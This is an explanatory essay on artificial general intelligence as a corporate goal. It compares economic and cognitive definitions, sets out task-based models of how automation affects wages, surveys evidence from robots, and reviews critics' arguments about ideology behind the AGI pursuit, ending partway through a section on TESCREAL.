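# Artificial general intelligence as a goal, its critics, and the proposal for pro-worker AI

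## What AGI means and how machines change the value of work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive or economically valuable work. Several leading AI companies are trying to build it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote in *Our principles* that the company wants to put "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that AGI is the wrong goal because it steers development towards replacing workers, reducing the value of the expertise people rely on for a living. They would rather see companies build "pro-worker AI", which makes human skills and expertise more valuable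 by expanding what workers can do. They regard automation as a normal and often beneficial part of economic history, but think the AI industry does too much of it and too little of anything else.

Judging that complaint requires knowing what the companies mean by AGI and how a machine that can do someone's work affects what that person earns.

### An economic definition and a cognitive one

In its charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The standard is paid work, so checking whether a system qualifies would mean listing what people earn money by doing, weighting each task by its value, and comparing the system with the people who do it now. The standard also changes with the economy, since what counts as valuable depends on what buyers will pay for. The word "autonomous" excludes a tool that works well only when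 an expert uses it. A system that met this definition could therefore do most of the work that people currently sell to employers.

The charter definition is a claim about labour, but a slightly weaker one than it first appears, because it doesn't include cost. An employer might keep a person if the machine were better but far more expensive.

Compare the definition that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, proposed: an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad, and at least as strong, as those of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten broad abilities, among them reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning on the spot, working memory and the storage of long-term memories. The division comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern clinical tests. Each ability counts for 10%, and a score of 100% is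 AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with both at zero on storing long-term memories. (OpenAI has released much stronger models since.)

That score does not take wages, prices or jobs into account. Hendrycks and colleagues say it measures human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and does not directly predict automation. Their test leaves out physical abilities, so a system could reach 100% and be unable to wire a house. It also leaves out most specialist skills, such as interpreting a heart scan or drafting a merger agreement, because a well-educated adult typically lacks them too. A narrow product can also be very valuable without being intelligent, and their example is the iPhone. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more affordably than people, making human labour economically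 obsolete. This is a higher bar than the one in OpenAI's charter, because it requires "almost all" tasks rather than "most" and includes cost.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who signed the cognitive definition, argues in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?* that economic definitions are a mistake because they mix facts about capital and wages with facts about cognition. That is a fair complaint if the question is what it takes to build a mind. But the mixture is what makes the charter definition interesting to anyone who wants to know what a company intends to do to the labour market.

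It is unclear how much the charter's wording matters, because company executives have used the term loosely. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, recounts that OpenAI's 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared AGI achieved by a different test, whether an AI could start a business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. That same month researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a cognitive standard of at least median human performance on each of ten mental faculties. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract.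 Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as confirmation that AGI has become a marketing term.

We can learn little about jobs from an announcement of that kind. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) examined the claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He tested it against several rival families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim passed only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under psychometric definitions, which include the ten-ability score. He could not reach a verdict under economic definitions, because that would require evidence that machines had in fact substituted for labour. He chose and scored the definitions alone, so another reader might score them differently. But whatever the scores, cognitive tests cannot show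 whether machines have taken over people's work.

The critics' definitions of AGI also vary. Acemoglu and colleagues quote the charter definition at the start of their paper, but later use AGI to mean machines that exceed all human capabilities, which is a much stricter standard. Acemoglu (2026) returns to the economic definition in *Pourquoi nous devons cesser de parler d’intelligence artificielle générale*, an essay that appeared in French that August. Under this definition, AI equals or surpasses people at most of the tasks with the greatest economic value. This weaker definition is enough for their argument about work.

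### Why pay depends on scarcity

Economists who study automation usually analyze work by task. A task is a unit of work, such as diagnosing a fault or welding a seam, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Automation means having machines do tasks that people did before, while augmentation means using machines to make people more capable at their work. For example, an electrician who switches from a manual wire-stripper to an electric one still does the wiring but gets more of it done.

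Augmentation does not by itself guarantee higher pay. If every electrician can wire twice as many offices in a week but customers do not want twice as many, the price of wiring drops, possibly by enough that electricians earn less than before.

An electrician sells expertise, the know-how that particular tasks require. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish this from skills, which they treat as broad capacities like analytical reasoning or dexterity. Skills are useful in many places and tend to hold their value, but expertise is narrow, so a new technology can quickly raise or destroy its market value. US statistical agencies did not recognise "data scientist" as an occupation until 2018, and by 2024 the country had 246,000 of them, with median earnings of $113,000. Employment of professional translators, by contrast, has begun to slip as translation software has become good and widely available.

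Expertise must be both useful and scarce to command high pay. The paper illustrates this by comparing crossing guards with air traffic controllers. School crossing guards, and the flaggers who direct traffic around roadworks, typically earn around $40,000 a year in the United States, while air traffic controllers typically earn about $145,000. Both jobs keep people from being killed by moving vehicles, and it would be hard to argue that the safety of schoolchildren matters less than that of airline passengers. But almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in one to three days, while a controller needs two to four years of college-level classroom training and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship. A school short of guards could therefore train parents, retirees or even air traffic controllers, but an airport could not fill a shortage of controllers with crossing guards.

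Two occupations cannot show that scarcity explains the whole pay gap, and Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that minimum-wage laws, collective bargaining and social norms also affect pay. But the comparison illustrates how a machine can cut someone's pay without taking the job away, which talk of "jobs lost to AI" tends to miss. If a device let any adult guide aircraft after three days of training, the work would be just as necessary and people would still do it, but controllers' salaries would fall towards those of crossing guards.

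The labour share is the fraction of income, or of value added, that goes to workers. The rest goes to the owners of capital such as machines, software and buildings. Between 1981 and 2016, labour's share of US national income fell from 58% to 52%, and its share of value added in manufacturing fell from 74% to 46%.

### The task model

Automation pushes wages down by moving tasks from workers to machines, and pushes them up by making those tasks cheaper, so the economy produces more and demand for everything, including labour, rises. In *Automation*, a survey of the research, Restrepo (2023) calls these the displacement effect and the productivity effect. The net change in wages depends on which effect is larger, as a very simple version of his model shows.

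Suppose that all output comes from a large number of tasks, that all workers are alike, and that buyers spend the same amount on every task whatever it costs. People do a share *s* of the tasks and machines do the rest. Spending on the tasks that people do is then *s* times output. If firms compete with one another, all of that spending ends up with the workers, so that:

wage = *s* × output / workers

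In this version *s* is also the labour share. Automation lowers *s*, which is displacement, and raises output, which is productivity.

To illustrate with round numbers, suppose *s* is 60%, close to labour's share of GDP in North America in 2020. New machines take over 1% of all tasks and do them 10% more cheaply than people did. Labour's share of tasks falls from 60% to 59%, a drop of one sixtieth, which alone lowers the wage by 1.7%.

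The gain in output is much smaller. A 10% saving on 1% of the economy's tasks adds about 0.1% to output. If the economy's stock of machines is fixed, nothing else happens, and wages fall by about 1.6%.

For wages to hold, output would have to rise by 1.7%, all of it from savings on 1% of tasks. When spending on every task is equal, output behaves like a geometric average of the tasks, so doing 1% of them *k* times more cheaply multiplies output by *k* to the power 0.01. That equals 1.017 when *k* is a little over five, so machines would have to be roughly five times cheaper than people to leave the wage where it was. Machines that are only 10% cheaper lower it. Economists call technology that displaces people but saves little "so-so" automation.

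The result changes if firms can get as many machines as they want at a fixed price. When the stock of machines is fixed, the newly automated tasks draw machines away from the old ones, machines become scarcer, and their owners collect about 2.6% more per machine. When supply is unlimited, firms order more machines until the return falls to its original level. The extra machines raise output by about 1.9%, slightly more than the 1.7% that displacement takes away, so the wage rises by about 0.2%. The cost saving gives the same answer. Automation saves 0.1% of total costs, competition stops firms from keeping the saving, and the price of machines is fixed, so the whole saving goes to workers. Their pay is 60% of costs, and 0.1% divided by 0.6 is just under 0.2%.

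| | Capital stock fixed | Capital supplied freely |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of machines | no change | +4.4% |
| Output | +0.1% | +1.9% |
| Return on each machine | +2.6% | no change |
| Wage | −1.6% | +0.2% |
| Labour share | 60% → 59% | 60% → 59% |

The labour share falls to 59% either way. Automation can therefore raise pay while reducing labour's share of income, so a falling labour share is not by itself evidence of falling wages.

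Free supply is the more natural assumption for the long run, when there is time to build machines, and a fixed stock is more natural for the short run. Restrepo assumes free supply and shows that, in any competitive economy with constant returns to scale, average wages rise by enough to absorb the whole productivity gain. Competition matters because a seller of machines with the power to hold up its price could keep the 0.1% for itself.

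### What the average hides

So far the model has treated all workers as alike, which is its least realistic assumption. Suppose instead that there are two equal groups, clerks and carers, and that each group does 30% of the tasks and cannot do the other's work. The machines take over the same 1% of tasks, at the same 10% saving and with capital in free supply, but all of those tasks belonged to the clerks. The clerks' share of tasks falls from 30% to 29%, a loss of 3.3%, and the growth in output makes up only part of it, so their pay falls by about 1.5%. The carers lose no tasks, and their pay rises by about 1.9%. Average pay still rises by 0.2%. For the clerks to break even, the machines would have to do the work at little more than a third of its former cost.

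This matches Restrepo's general result that a displaced group's real wages fall only if its members cannot easily move to other tasks and the cost savings are also small. If clerks could become carers by accepting a slightly lower wage, the two groups would share the shock and everyone would be a little better off. If the savings were very large, the growth in output would raise the clerks' real wages too. He also cites an estimate that automation has raised the general level of US wages by 6% since 1980, a period in which pay for workers without college degrees stagnated.

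The effect of automation on workers also depends on which tasks the machines take over, and a model that only counts tasks does not capture this. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of Hollywood screenwriters, who welcomed the word processor but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Both automate work that writers used to do, but the word processor took over retyping, which nobody paid screenwriters for, while AI threatens to make crafting stories cheap.

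Technology can also push *s* back up by creating new work that needs new human expertise. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five types of technology and base their proposal on this one. The example of the clerks and carers does not show how far new work could offset automation on the scale that AI companies have in mind, because Restrepo's formulas are approximations for a small batch of newly automated tasks. A system that met OpenAI's charter definition, and was cheap enough to use, would open most paid tasks to automation, so the clerks would be looking for care work while carers' tasks were being automated too.

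## The economic case that the AGI goal leads to replacing workers

Acemoglu thinks the AGI goal amounts to opening most paid tasks to automation, whatever the companies say about benefiting humanity. He was one of almost 2,000 people who signed a statement urging economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI towards complementing people. In a post on X about the statement, quoted in the Axios article *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, he called the current focus on AGI "in all but name, an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work". In an August 2026 essay for *Nature*, he argued that people should stop talking about AGI.

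The argument starts from the definition of AGI. If a laboratory defines success as outperforming people at valuable work, its researchers will pick tasks that people already do, build systems to do them, and compare the results with human performance. A system that outperforms people at a task can readily replace them. Its seller can offer employers a saving on wages, and employers who buy it need fewer people with that expertise, or people with less of it. Pay then falls, as air traffic controllers' pay would if anyone could guide aircraft after three days of training. More of the income goes to the machines' owners, and because capital ownership is much more concentrated than wages, the gap between the richest households and everyone else grows.

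Acemoglu and colleagues point to the handloom weavers of the early Industrial Revolution, whose earnings fell by two-thirds in the first decades of the 19th century. There was plenty of work, because factories were producing far more cloth than before. But the mills did not need skilled weavers. They mostly hired indentured children and unmarried women, since the work required only dexterity and a high tolerance for discomfort.

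This argument is weakest where it moves from what a system can do to what people use it for, since an AI that outperforms a technician could also advise one. On a panel described in MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act*, Acemoglu answered that the ambition to build AGI is "the enemy of pro-worker AI" because it draws attention away from designing systems that extend what people can do. That is plausible for a company whose charter sets "highly autonomous" systems as the goal, because it has less reason to work on how an expert would question and correct the machine. But the charter's definition doesn't determine what employers buy, so the case must still explain why companies would build AI that replaces workers, and why employers would choose it, when AI that assists workers was also possible.

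### The Turing Trap

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who helped organise the statement that Acemoglu signed, gave such an account in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to the imitation game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Brynjolfsson accepts that human-like AI could bring much higher productivity, more leisure and a better understanding of the human mind. He objects to an excessive focus on it because AI can be powerful without resembling people, and machines that closely resemble workers take away those workers' bargaining power.

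Suppose a technician's work is worth $50 an hour to a firm that can't get it done any other way. She can bargain for up to $50. Then a machine comes on the market that could do the same work for $15 an hour. The firm now has no reason to pay her more than $15, and it doesn't even have to buy the machine, because the threat of buying it is enough. Suppose instead that the new product is a tool that raises the value of her work to $80 an hour but is useless without her. The firm now loses more if she leaves, so her bargaining position is stronger, unless the firm can easily hire someone else who uses the tool equally well.

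Brynjolfsson thinks workers who lose their economic leverage also lose political leverage. A strike, for example, has no force if production continues without the strikers. Most people would then depend on the few who control the technology and have little power to change that, which is why he calls it a trap.

He argues that technologists, business people and policymakers all have excess incentives to head towards it. For technologists, human performance is a convenient target because the tasks and the scores to beat already exist. Executives find it much easier to put a machine into one step of an existing process than to redesign the process around something new that people and machines could do together. Policymakers in many countries tax labour more heavily than capital. None of them has to wish workers harm for this to happen, because they benefit from automating while workers in general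 lose bargaining power.

A loss of bargaining power, though, is a transfer from workers to owners and does not in itself reduce total output, so someone who cares only about output needs another reason to object. Brynjolfsson argues that automating existing work has limited benefits. He imagines that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek myth, had automated all the work of his time, such as herding sheep, making clay pots and repairing carts. The Greeks would have had a great deal of leisure, but their health and living standards would have been far below ours, because most of the improvement since then came from goods and services that did not exist yet. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about the Ford Motor Company, which people remember for products that changed their lives, not for cutting costs by a few percentage points. Cars also created work for mechanics.

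Brynjolfsson's argument about output works well against a narrow focus on cutting costs, but it is much less convincing against AGI. Daedalus's machines could only repeat what the Greeks already knew how to do. A system that outperformed people at most valuable work would probably also outperform them at research, and could invent new goods itself. Output would then no longer be limited in the same way, but producing it would not require hiring many people, which would strengthen Brynjolfsson's argument about bargaining power.

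### Why firms might automate too much

A simpler objection is that if tools that extend workers' abilities produced more value, firms that bought them would make more money, and somebody would build them. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that such tools may be infeasible, or less profitable than replacing people. But they also think managers sometimes gain from automating even when it lowers output, because some workers earn rents, meaning pay above what they could get elsewhere.

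Rents are pay above what a worker could earn elsewhere. A union may win them, a licensing rule may protect them, or an employer may pay them to keep staff motivated. Extra pay for dangerous work or rare skills does not count. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2024) analyzes what happens when a machine costs less than the worker's wage but more than the worker could earn in another job.

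In a simple example, a factory worker earns $27 an hour, and her next-best job would pay $20, which is also what her work would be worth there. If the firm replaces her with a machine that costs $24 an hour, it saves $3 an hour, and she loses $7 an hour by moving to the other job. The firm's gain comes out of her lost wages, and output net of the machine's cost falls by $4, because the economy spends $24 worth of steel, electricity and engineering to free up an hour of work worth $20.

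Suppose a worker earns $27 in a job but could earn only $20 elsewhere. The extra $7 is a rent. If a machine that can do her job costs between $20 and $27, the firm saves money by replacing her, but she loses more than the firm saves. The firm would not have bought that machine if her wage had been $20. If the machine costs $15, she still loses $7, but the firm saves $12, so the economy gains $5. Rents therefore lead firms to automate some jobs that would be better left alone, as well as others that are well worth automating.

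The $27 wage is 35% above the $20 alternative, about the average premium Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate for the jobs that US workers lost to automation between 1980 and 2016. They divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, sex, age and ethnic background and looked at how pay had changed within each group. The groups most exposed to automation had the largest losses between the 70th and 95th percentiles of their own pay range. This fits the idea that firms automate the jobs with the highest rents, because those jobs are near the top of each group's range. The exposed groups had also moved more than other groups out of jobs that seem to pay rents, judging by pay gaps between industries and occupations, how much pay people lose after a layoff, and how rarely people quit.

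By their estimate, automation caused 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, and 10 of those 52 percentage points came from lost rents. They also estimate that the cost savings from automation would have raised total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital, by 3% over the period. Targeting high-rent jobs cancelled 60–90% of that gain, leaving only 0.3–1.3%. Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, quotes Acemoglu as saying that many managers might be happy to give up 1% of productivity if profits rose.

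The 60–90% figure depends heavily on the premium being a true rent. If part of the 35% was a reward for skills that do not show up in the data, the displaced workers were worth more to other employers than the model assumes, and automation wasted less. The model also treats the premium as rigid. A union that learned about the $24 machine might settle for $23. The worker would then take a $4 pay cut but keep her job, and the economy would lose nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that such efficient bargaining is an exception to their result. Even on their own figures, US automation raised productivity overall.

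It is also unclear how well the rent argument applies to AGI. In the example, automation is wasteful only if the machine costs between $20 and $27 an hour. An AI that did the job for $2 an hour would be worth buying even for the economy as a whole, although the worker would lose at least as much, and more if AI was also taking over the jobs she might move to. So the rent argument works best against expensive and mediocre automation. If AGI turns out to be cheap, the critics have to rely more on arguments about who receives the gains, or about harms that employers do not pay for. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that job losses, especially when concentrated in one community, contribute to early deaths, family breakdown and drug abuse.

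Employers in conflict with a union may also want to automate so that they depend less on its members. A tool that made those workers more essential would increase that dependence.

### Why developers might not offer an alternative

The argument about the companies that build AI relies more on reasoning than on measurement. On the panel described by MIT Sloan, Acemoglu said that technology companies' business models "are not really aligned" with helping workers, since most large vendors profit from automation, scale and collecting data. Electricians and nurses would also need more than a general-purpose model. They would need a reliable system trained on data from their own field. Collecting that data takes time, and Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that automation products are often ready to sell sooner.

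An early lead of this kind can last. A company that has spent years learning to build and sell automation software already has the engineers, customers and sales staff to make and sell more, and it may see a tool that makes workers more valuable as a threat to its main product. Economists call this path dependence. Start-ups also have reason to make what the large companies want, because they often build on those companies' platforms and hope to sell to them. Workers may add to the problem by resisting tools that require them to learn new skills. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame an ideological attachment to AGI within the field.

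Still, they concede that the market should correct some of this in the long run if doing so is profitable. Path dependence therefore explains a delay better than it explains a permanent shortage. Rents are different because a firm that replaces a high-rent worker is already maximising its profit and has no mistake to correct.

The expectation of AGI could also discourage investment in tools that help workers. For example, a hospital group might consider spending $10 million on a diagnostic assistant for its nurses, including training. If the group gained $2.5 million a year from it, the project would pay for itself in four years. But an executive who expects AGI to make the nurses' tasks obsolete in three years would turn it down. If enough executives did the same, developers would see no demand for such tools and would not build them. Employers would then have fewer ways to use a more capable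 AI alongside their staff when it arrived, so the expectation that AGI will replace workers would have helped to bring that about.

Acemoglu and colleagues list this separately from market failures and doubt that it is the whole story, though they say people frequently use AGI's expected arrival to argue against other long-term investments. If the executive is right about the timing, turning the project down is sensible. Acemoglu and colleagues consider AGI distant, so they see a larger loss than someone who expects it soon would. But their advice does not depend entirely on that forecast, since they also say it is foolish to treat AGI as certain. An executive who gave it only a 50% chance of arriving within three years might still find the assistant worth buying.

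### Evidence from robots and wages

Critics base much of their confidence on what earlier machines did to workers. The best-known study, *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), examined industrial robots, which are reprogrammable machines that can weld, paint, assemble or pack without a human operator. Their number in the United States and western Europe rose fourfold between 1993 and 2007, an increase in the United States of about one robot for every thousand workers.

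Acemoglu and Restrepo compared commuting zones, which are local labour markets, by their exposure to robots. Some industries adopted robots much faster than others, and the car industry alone had 38% of them, so a zone with many car workers was more exposed than one with many insurance clerks. But US carmakers might have bought robots because of a problem that was also hurting their workers, and the comparison would then wrongly attribute that harm to robots. To reduce this risk, the study measured exposure using the spread of robots through the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them.

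They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six jobs per robot, and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure. Some of the lost jobs were in construction, shops and personal services, because people with less money spend less locally. The rest of the country gained somewhat from cheaper goods. After allowing for this, the estimates drop to 0.2 percentage points for employment, 0.42% for wages and 3.3 jobs per robot.

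The local estimates are fairly solid. Exposed zones followed a similar path to other zones between 1970 and 1990, before robots spread, and the results hold when the car industry is excluded. A shock that hit the same industries in all rich countries could still bias the estimates, although Acemoglu and Restrepo checked several candidates and ruled them out. The national figures are less certain because they rely on a model of how zones trade with each other. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels used the same robot data to compare industries across countries and found that robots raised productivity and wages but reduced the employment of low-skilled workers. The wage results can be reconciled because pay in an industry can rise while the people it no longer employs earn less. A study of whole local labour markets includes both groups.

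Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2022 study of wage inequality covered automation in general. They estimated the share of each group's tasks that machines had taken over since 1980 for 500 groups of workers, based on how much routine work the group did and which industries it worked in. They then compared this share with the change in the group's pay. They concluded that 50% to 70% of the changes in the US wage structure came from the relative decline in pay of groups that did routine work in rapidly automating industries. The later estimate of 52% comes from adding rents to the same framework.

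One version of their measure treats a fall in an industry's labour share as a sign of automation, but such falls, including the 28-point drop in US manufacturing between 1981 and 2016, could have other causes. IEA (2025), a lecture for the International Economic Association, also shows pronounced declines in retail and wholesale trade, and lists institutions and globalisation among the potential explanations. Weaker unions could leave workers with a smaller share of what a firm earns even if its machines stayed the same. A manufacturer that moved its most labour-intensive work abroad would have a lower labour share at home. Another explanation, which Autor has developed with other co-authors, is that sales have shifted towards very large and profitable firms, where wages are a small part of value added.

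Automation explains some things that these alternatives do not. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industries that adopted more robots had lower labour shares and less employment but higher productivity, and weaker unions alone would not obviously produce that combination. Robot adoption was also not strongly correlated with offshoring or with competition from Chinese and Mexican imports. This is good evidence that automation contributed to the fall in labour's share, but it doesn't show how many of the 28 points are due to automation.

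The longer record also makes it hard to blame automation alone. Acemoglu and colleagues note that labour's share of US income rose during the first eight decades of the 20th century, while machines took over tasks throughout the economy. They attribute the rise mainly to new kinds of work. New work kept appearing after 1980, but much of it was in professional, technical and managerial occupations, which often require a degree. Most of the factory and office workers whom automation was displacing did not have one.

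### How far robots are a guide to AI

Robots took over routine manual work, and their effects were concentrated among blue-collar and assembly workers. Office software is arguably more similar to AI than robots are, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot study found negative effects on jobs and wages from robots but not from other information technology. A critic can reply that AGI is supposed to do a whole job without an operator, which makes it more like a robot than a spreadsheet. The history supports the critics to the extent that companies build and sell AI as a replacement for workers, but it does not show whether they will.

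Acemoglu and colleagues themselves think AI differs from earlier computers in a way that should favour workers. Conventional software follows exact rules, so it can do routine tasks unattended. AI learns from examples and can help with tasks that require judgement, but it makes mistakes. A product that replaces a person has to be nearly flawless, while an assistant can be less reliable because its user can catch the errors. This reasonably explains why unreliable AI makes a better assistant than replacement, but it also implies that AI becomes a better replacement as it becomes more reliable. The argument therefore gets weaker as companies get closer to AGI.

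AI may also spread faster than robots did. About two-thirds of the cost of an industrial robot goes on local specialists who install, program and maintain it. Software doesn't need physical installation, although firms still have to reorganise their work around it, which can take years. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) point out that earlier technologies usually changed employment gradually, even when the breakthrough was sudden. Agriculture's share of US employment fell by about 20% per decade between 1880 and 1970, slow enough for much of the change to happen through farmers' children taking other jobs.

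The largest difference is scale. The robot estimates describe what happened when the United States added one robot per thousand workers over 14 years, while people still did most of the economy's tasks. A welder who lost his job to a robot could look for work driving a truck or working in a warehouse, even if it paid less. If AI could do those jobs too, multiplying 3.3 jobs by the number of machines would not give a sensible forecast, because the estimate depends on displaced workers having other jobs to move to.

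## The claim that a small group's ideology set the goal

Profit better explains why a firm sells a machine that replaces a welder than why anyone would set out to build one that can do almost everything people do, especially before there was any sign that this would make money. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the pursuit of AGI partly to an ideological attachment to it within the field. Other critics make much stronger claims about whose ideology it was, and evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to another.

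### Turing's aim and machine usefulness

The mildest claim is about what computer scientists admire. In *Power and Progress* (2023), a history of who gains from new technology, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that the field took up Turing's aim of building machines that match human thinking and neglected "machine usefulness", or how much a machine helps the people who use it. They prefer engineers such as Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory developed the computer mouse, and J. C. R. Licklider, who wanted people and computers to work as partners.

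An aim like this can spread without a conspiracy, because people who have succeeded once and have the attention of the press can get others to adopt their vision of the next project. Acemoglu and Johnson's example is Ferdinand de Lesseps, the French diplomat behind the Suez Canal. His success there persuaded investors to back a canal without locks in Panama, where the terrain and tropical disease made the plan hopeless. More than 20,000 people died, and the company collapsed in 1889. Acemoglu and Johnson think technology industry leaders now have this kind of power. But they don't blame vision alone, and also point to managers who came to see labour as a cost to cut and unions too weak to stop them.

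The early documents show that AI researchers wanted to reproduce human intelligence. The field got its name from a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. The organisers' proposal, quoted in IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. That was about three decades before an organised transhumanist movement existed, so the ambition is older than the groups that other critics blame for it.

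The claim that computing as a whole neglected usefulness is harder to defend. The personal computer and the internet came largely from people who wanted to help users, and for decades both were far bigger commercial successes than AI. They also spread through American offices while labour's share of national income was falling, and employers clearly used office computers to replace some clerks. A designer's intention to help people seems to have limited influence on how employers use the product. Acemoglu and Johnson can answer that managers' vision of cutting costs prevailed, but that would make managers more important than Turing in explaining what happened.

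### A vision that concentrates control

In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues blame the vision of the leading laboratories. They criticise "actually existing AI", meaning AI as the most powerful companies imagine, fund and build it. They deliberately avoid attacking AGI, because they consider it too poorly defined to oppose and worry that opposing it would make it look like a meaningful goal. They find that the mission statements of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook's AI laboratory share commitments to surpassing people and to autonomy from them, and argue that centralisation follows from these commitments.

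They reason that anyone who judges a system by what it can do alone will want to put as many resources as possible into it and involve as few people as possible. A small group of engineers then directs a great deal of capital. Their example is the $1 billion that Microsoft invested, through OpenAI, in developing the language model GPT-3 with a staff of about 150. They calculate that this was roughly the same investment per employee as at Gosplan, the Soviet state planning agency, in 1975. They also rewrite OpenAI's mission as a plan for "universal central planning" by a technocratic elite.

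The mission statements and the concentration of money are both documented, but the claim that the first caused the second is an interpretation. A simpler explanation is that large models are expensive to train, so whoever builds them needs a lot of capital. Factories for advanced computer chips also concentrate billions of dollars in a few companies, which can be explained without a theory of autonomous intelligence.

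Siddarth and colleagues anticipate the objection that capitalism is the cause. They point out that social media companies optimise for clicks and engagement, which correlate poorly with customer satisfaction and do not capture the lifetime profit from a user. They conclude that the habit of turning every problem into a number to maximise comes from the way AI researchers think, independently of the profit motive. They also note that cryptocurrency is at least as capitalist but has done different kinds of harm. However, a company that will not know a user's lifetime profit for ten years has an ordinary commercial reason to measure clicks today.

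The paper's own examples of better AI somewhat weaken its argument. It praises DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, because it helps medical researchers by doing something computers were already better at than people. It also mentions Copilot, a programming assistant based on OpenAI's work, as a system that relies on the person using it. Both laboratories built tools that complement people while pursuing the vision that the paper criticises. How the laboratories divide their budgets between such tools and autonomous systems would be better evidence than their mission statements.

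### Who named AGI and who paid for it

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that could be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. His definition, much like the one in OpenAI's charter, was based on the ability to replace humans, but few people noticed it.

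The term spread by a different route. In about 2002 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on machines with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that the provisional title was "Real AI", which he knew was too controversial, so he emailed friends for suggestions. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it but liked the alternatives less, and he used it for the book and then more widely. He has said that the name partly echoed the "general intelligence", or *g* factor, that psychologists infer from IQ tests. *A note on AGI as concept* (2022) describes the adoption of the term as an attempt to rebrand AI to suit grander hopes.

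Goertzel had such hopes, and later wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, which predicts that humans will merge with technology and that some will upload their minds. He moved in circles that overlapped with the Extropians, who formed the first organised transhumanist movement around 1990. Nick Bostrom, later an Oxford philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, both took part in it. In 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, the website around which the rationalist community grew.

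These people had direct links to the companies. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, also co-founded two organisations that work on risks to humanity's survival. In 2015 Altman and Elon Musk started OpenAI with other wealthy backers, including Peter Thiel. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when the subject was unfashionable, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. The post is notable evidence because Altman headed OpenAI, though he may have been partly teasing, since Yudkowsky by then wanted AI development stopped.

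The record supports the claim that a small community named the goal, kept it alive when most researchers ignored it, and helped pay for the first two large laboratories that pursued it. We cannot tell from the record whether similar laboratories would have appeared without that community, perhaps a few years later, once the technology had improved.

The pursuit of AGI also has influences that fit no single ideology. Hassabis has called Iain M. Banks's Culture novels the best picture of a future after AGI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has drawn on them too. Banks was a socialist, and his novels describe a society in which machines have made money unnecessary. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, led colleagues there in chants of "Feel the AGI!", according to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*. The chants show that people at the company believed in the goal, but they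 are little evidence of which philosophy it came from.

### TESCREAL and the eugenics argument

The most ambitious version of this claim comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on algorithmic bias, and Émile Torres, a philosopher. In a 2024 paper, they trace the pursuit of AGI to a cluster of movements they call TESCREAL. Torres used to belong to one of these movements.

| Movement | Central idea |
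|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond present human limits |
| Extropianism | An early transhumanist movement committed to perpetual progress and self-transformation |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman, perhaps self-improving, AI will bring an abrupt break in history |
| Cosmism (modern) | People should merge with technology, settle space and re-engineer the universe |
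| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better and make better decisions |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public discussion with Gebru, Torres said the acronym began as a way to save space. The same people kept appearing in several movements, and listing every affiliation each time became unmanageable. Bostrom, for example, had ties to nearly all seven.

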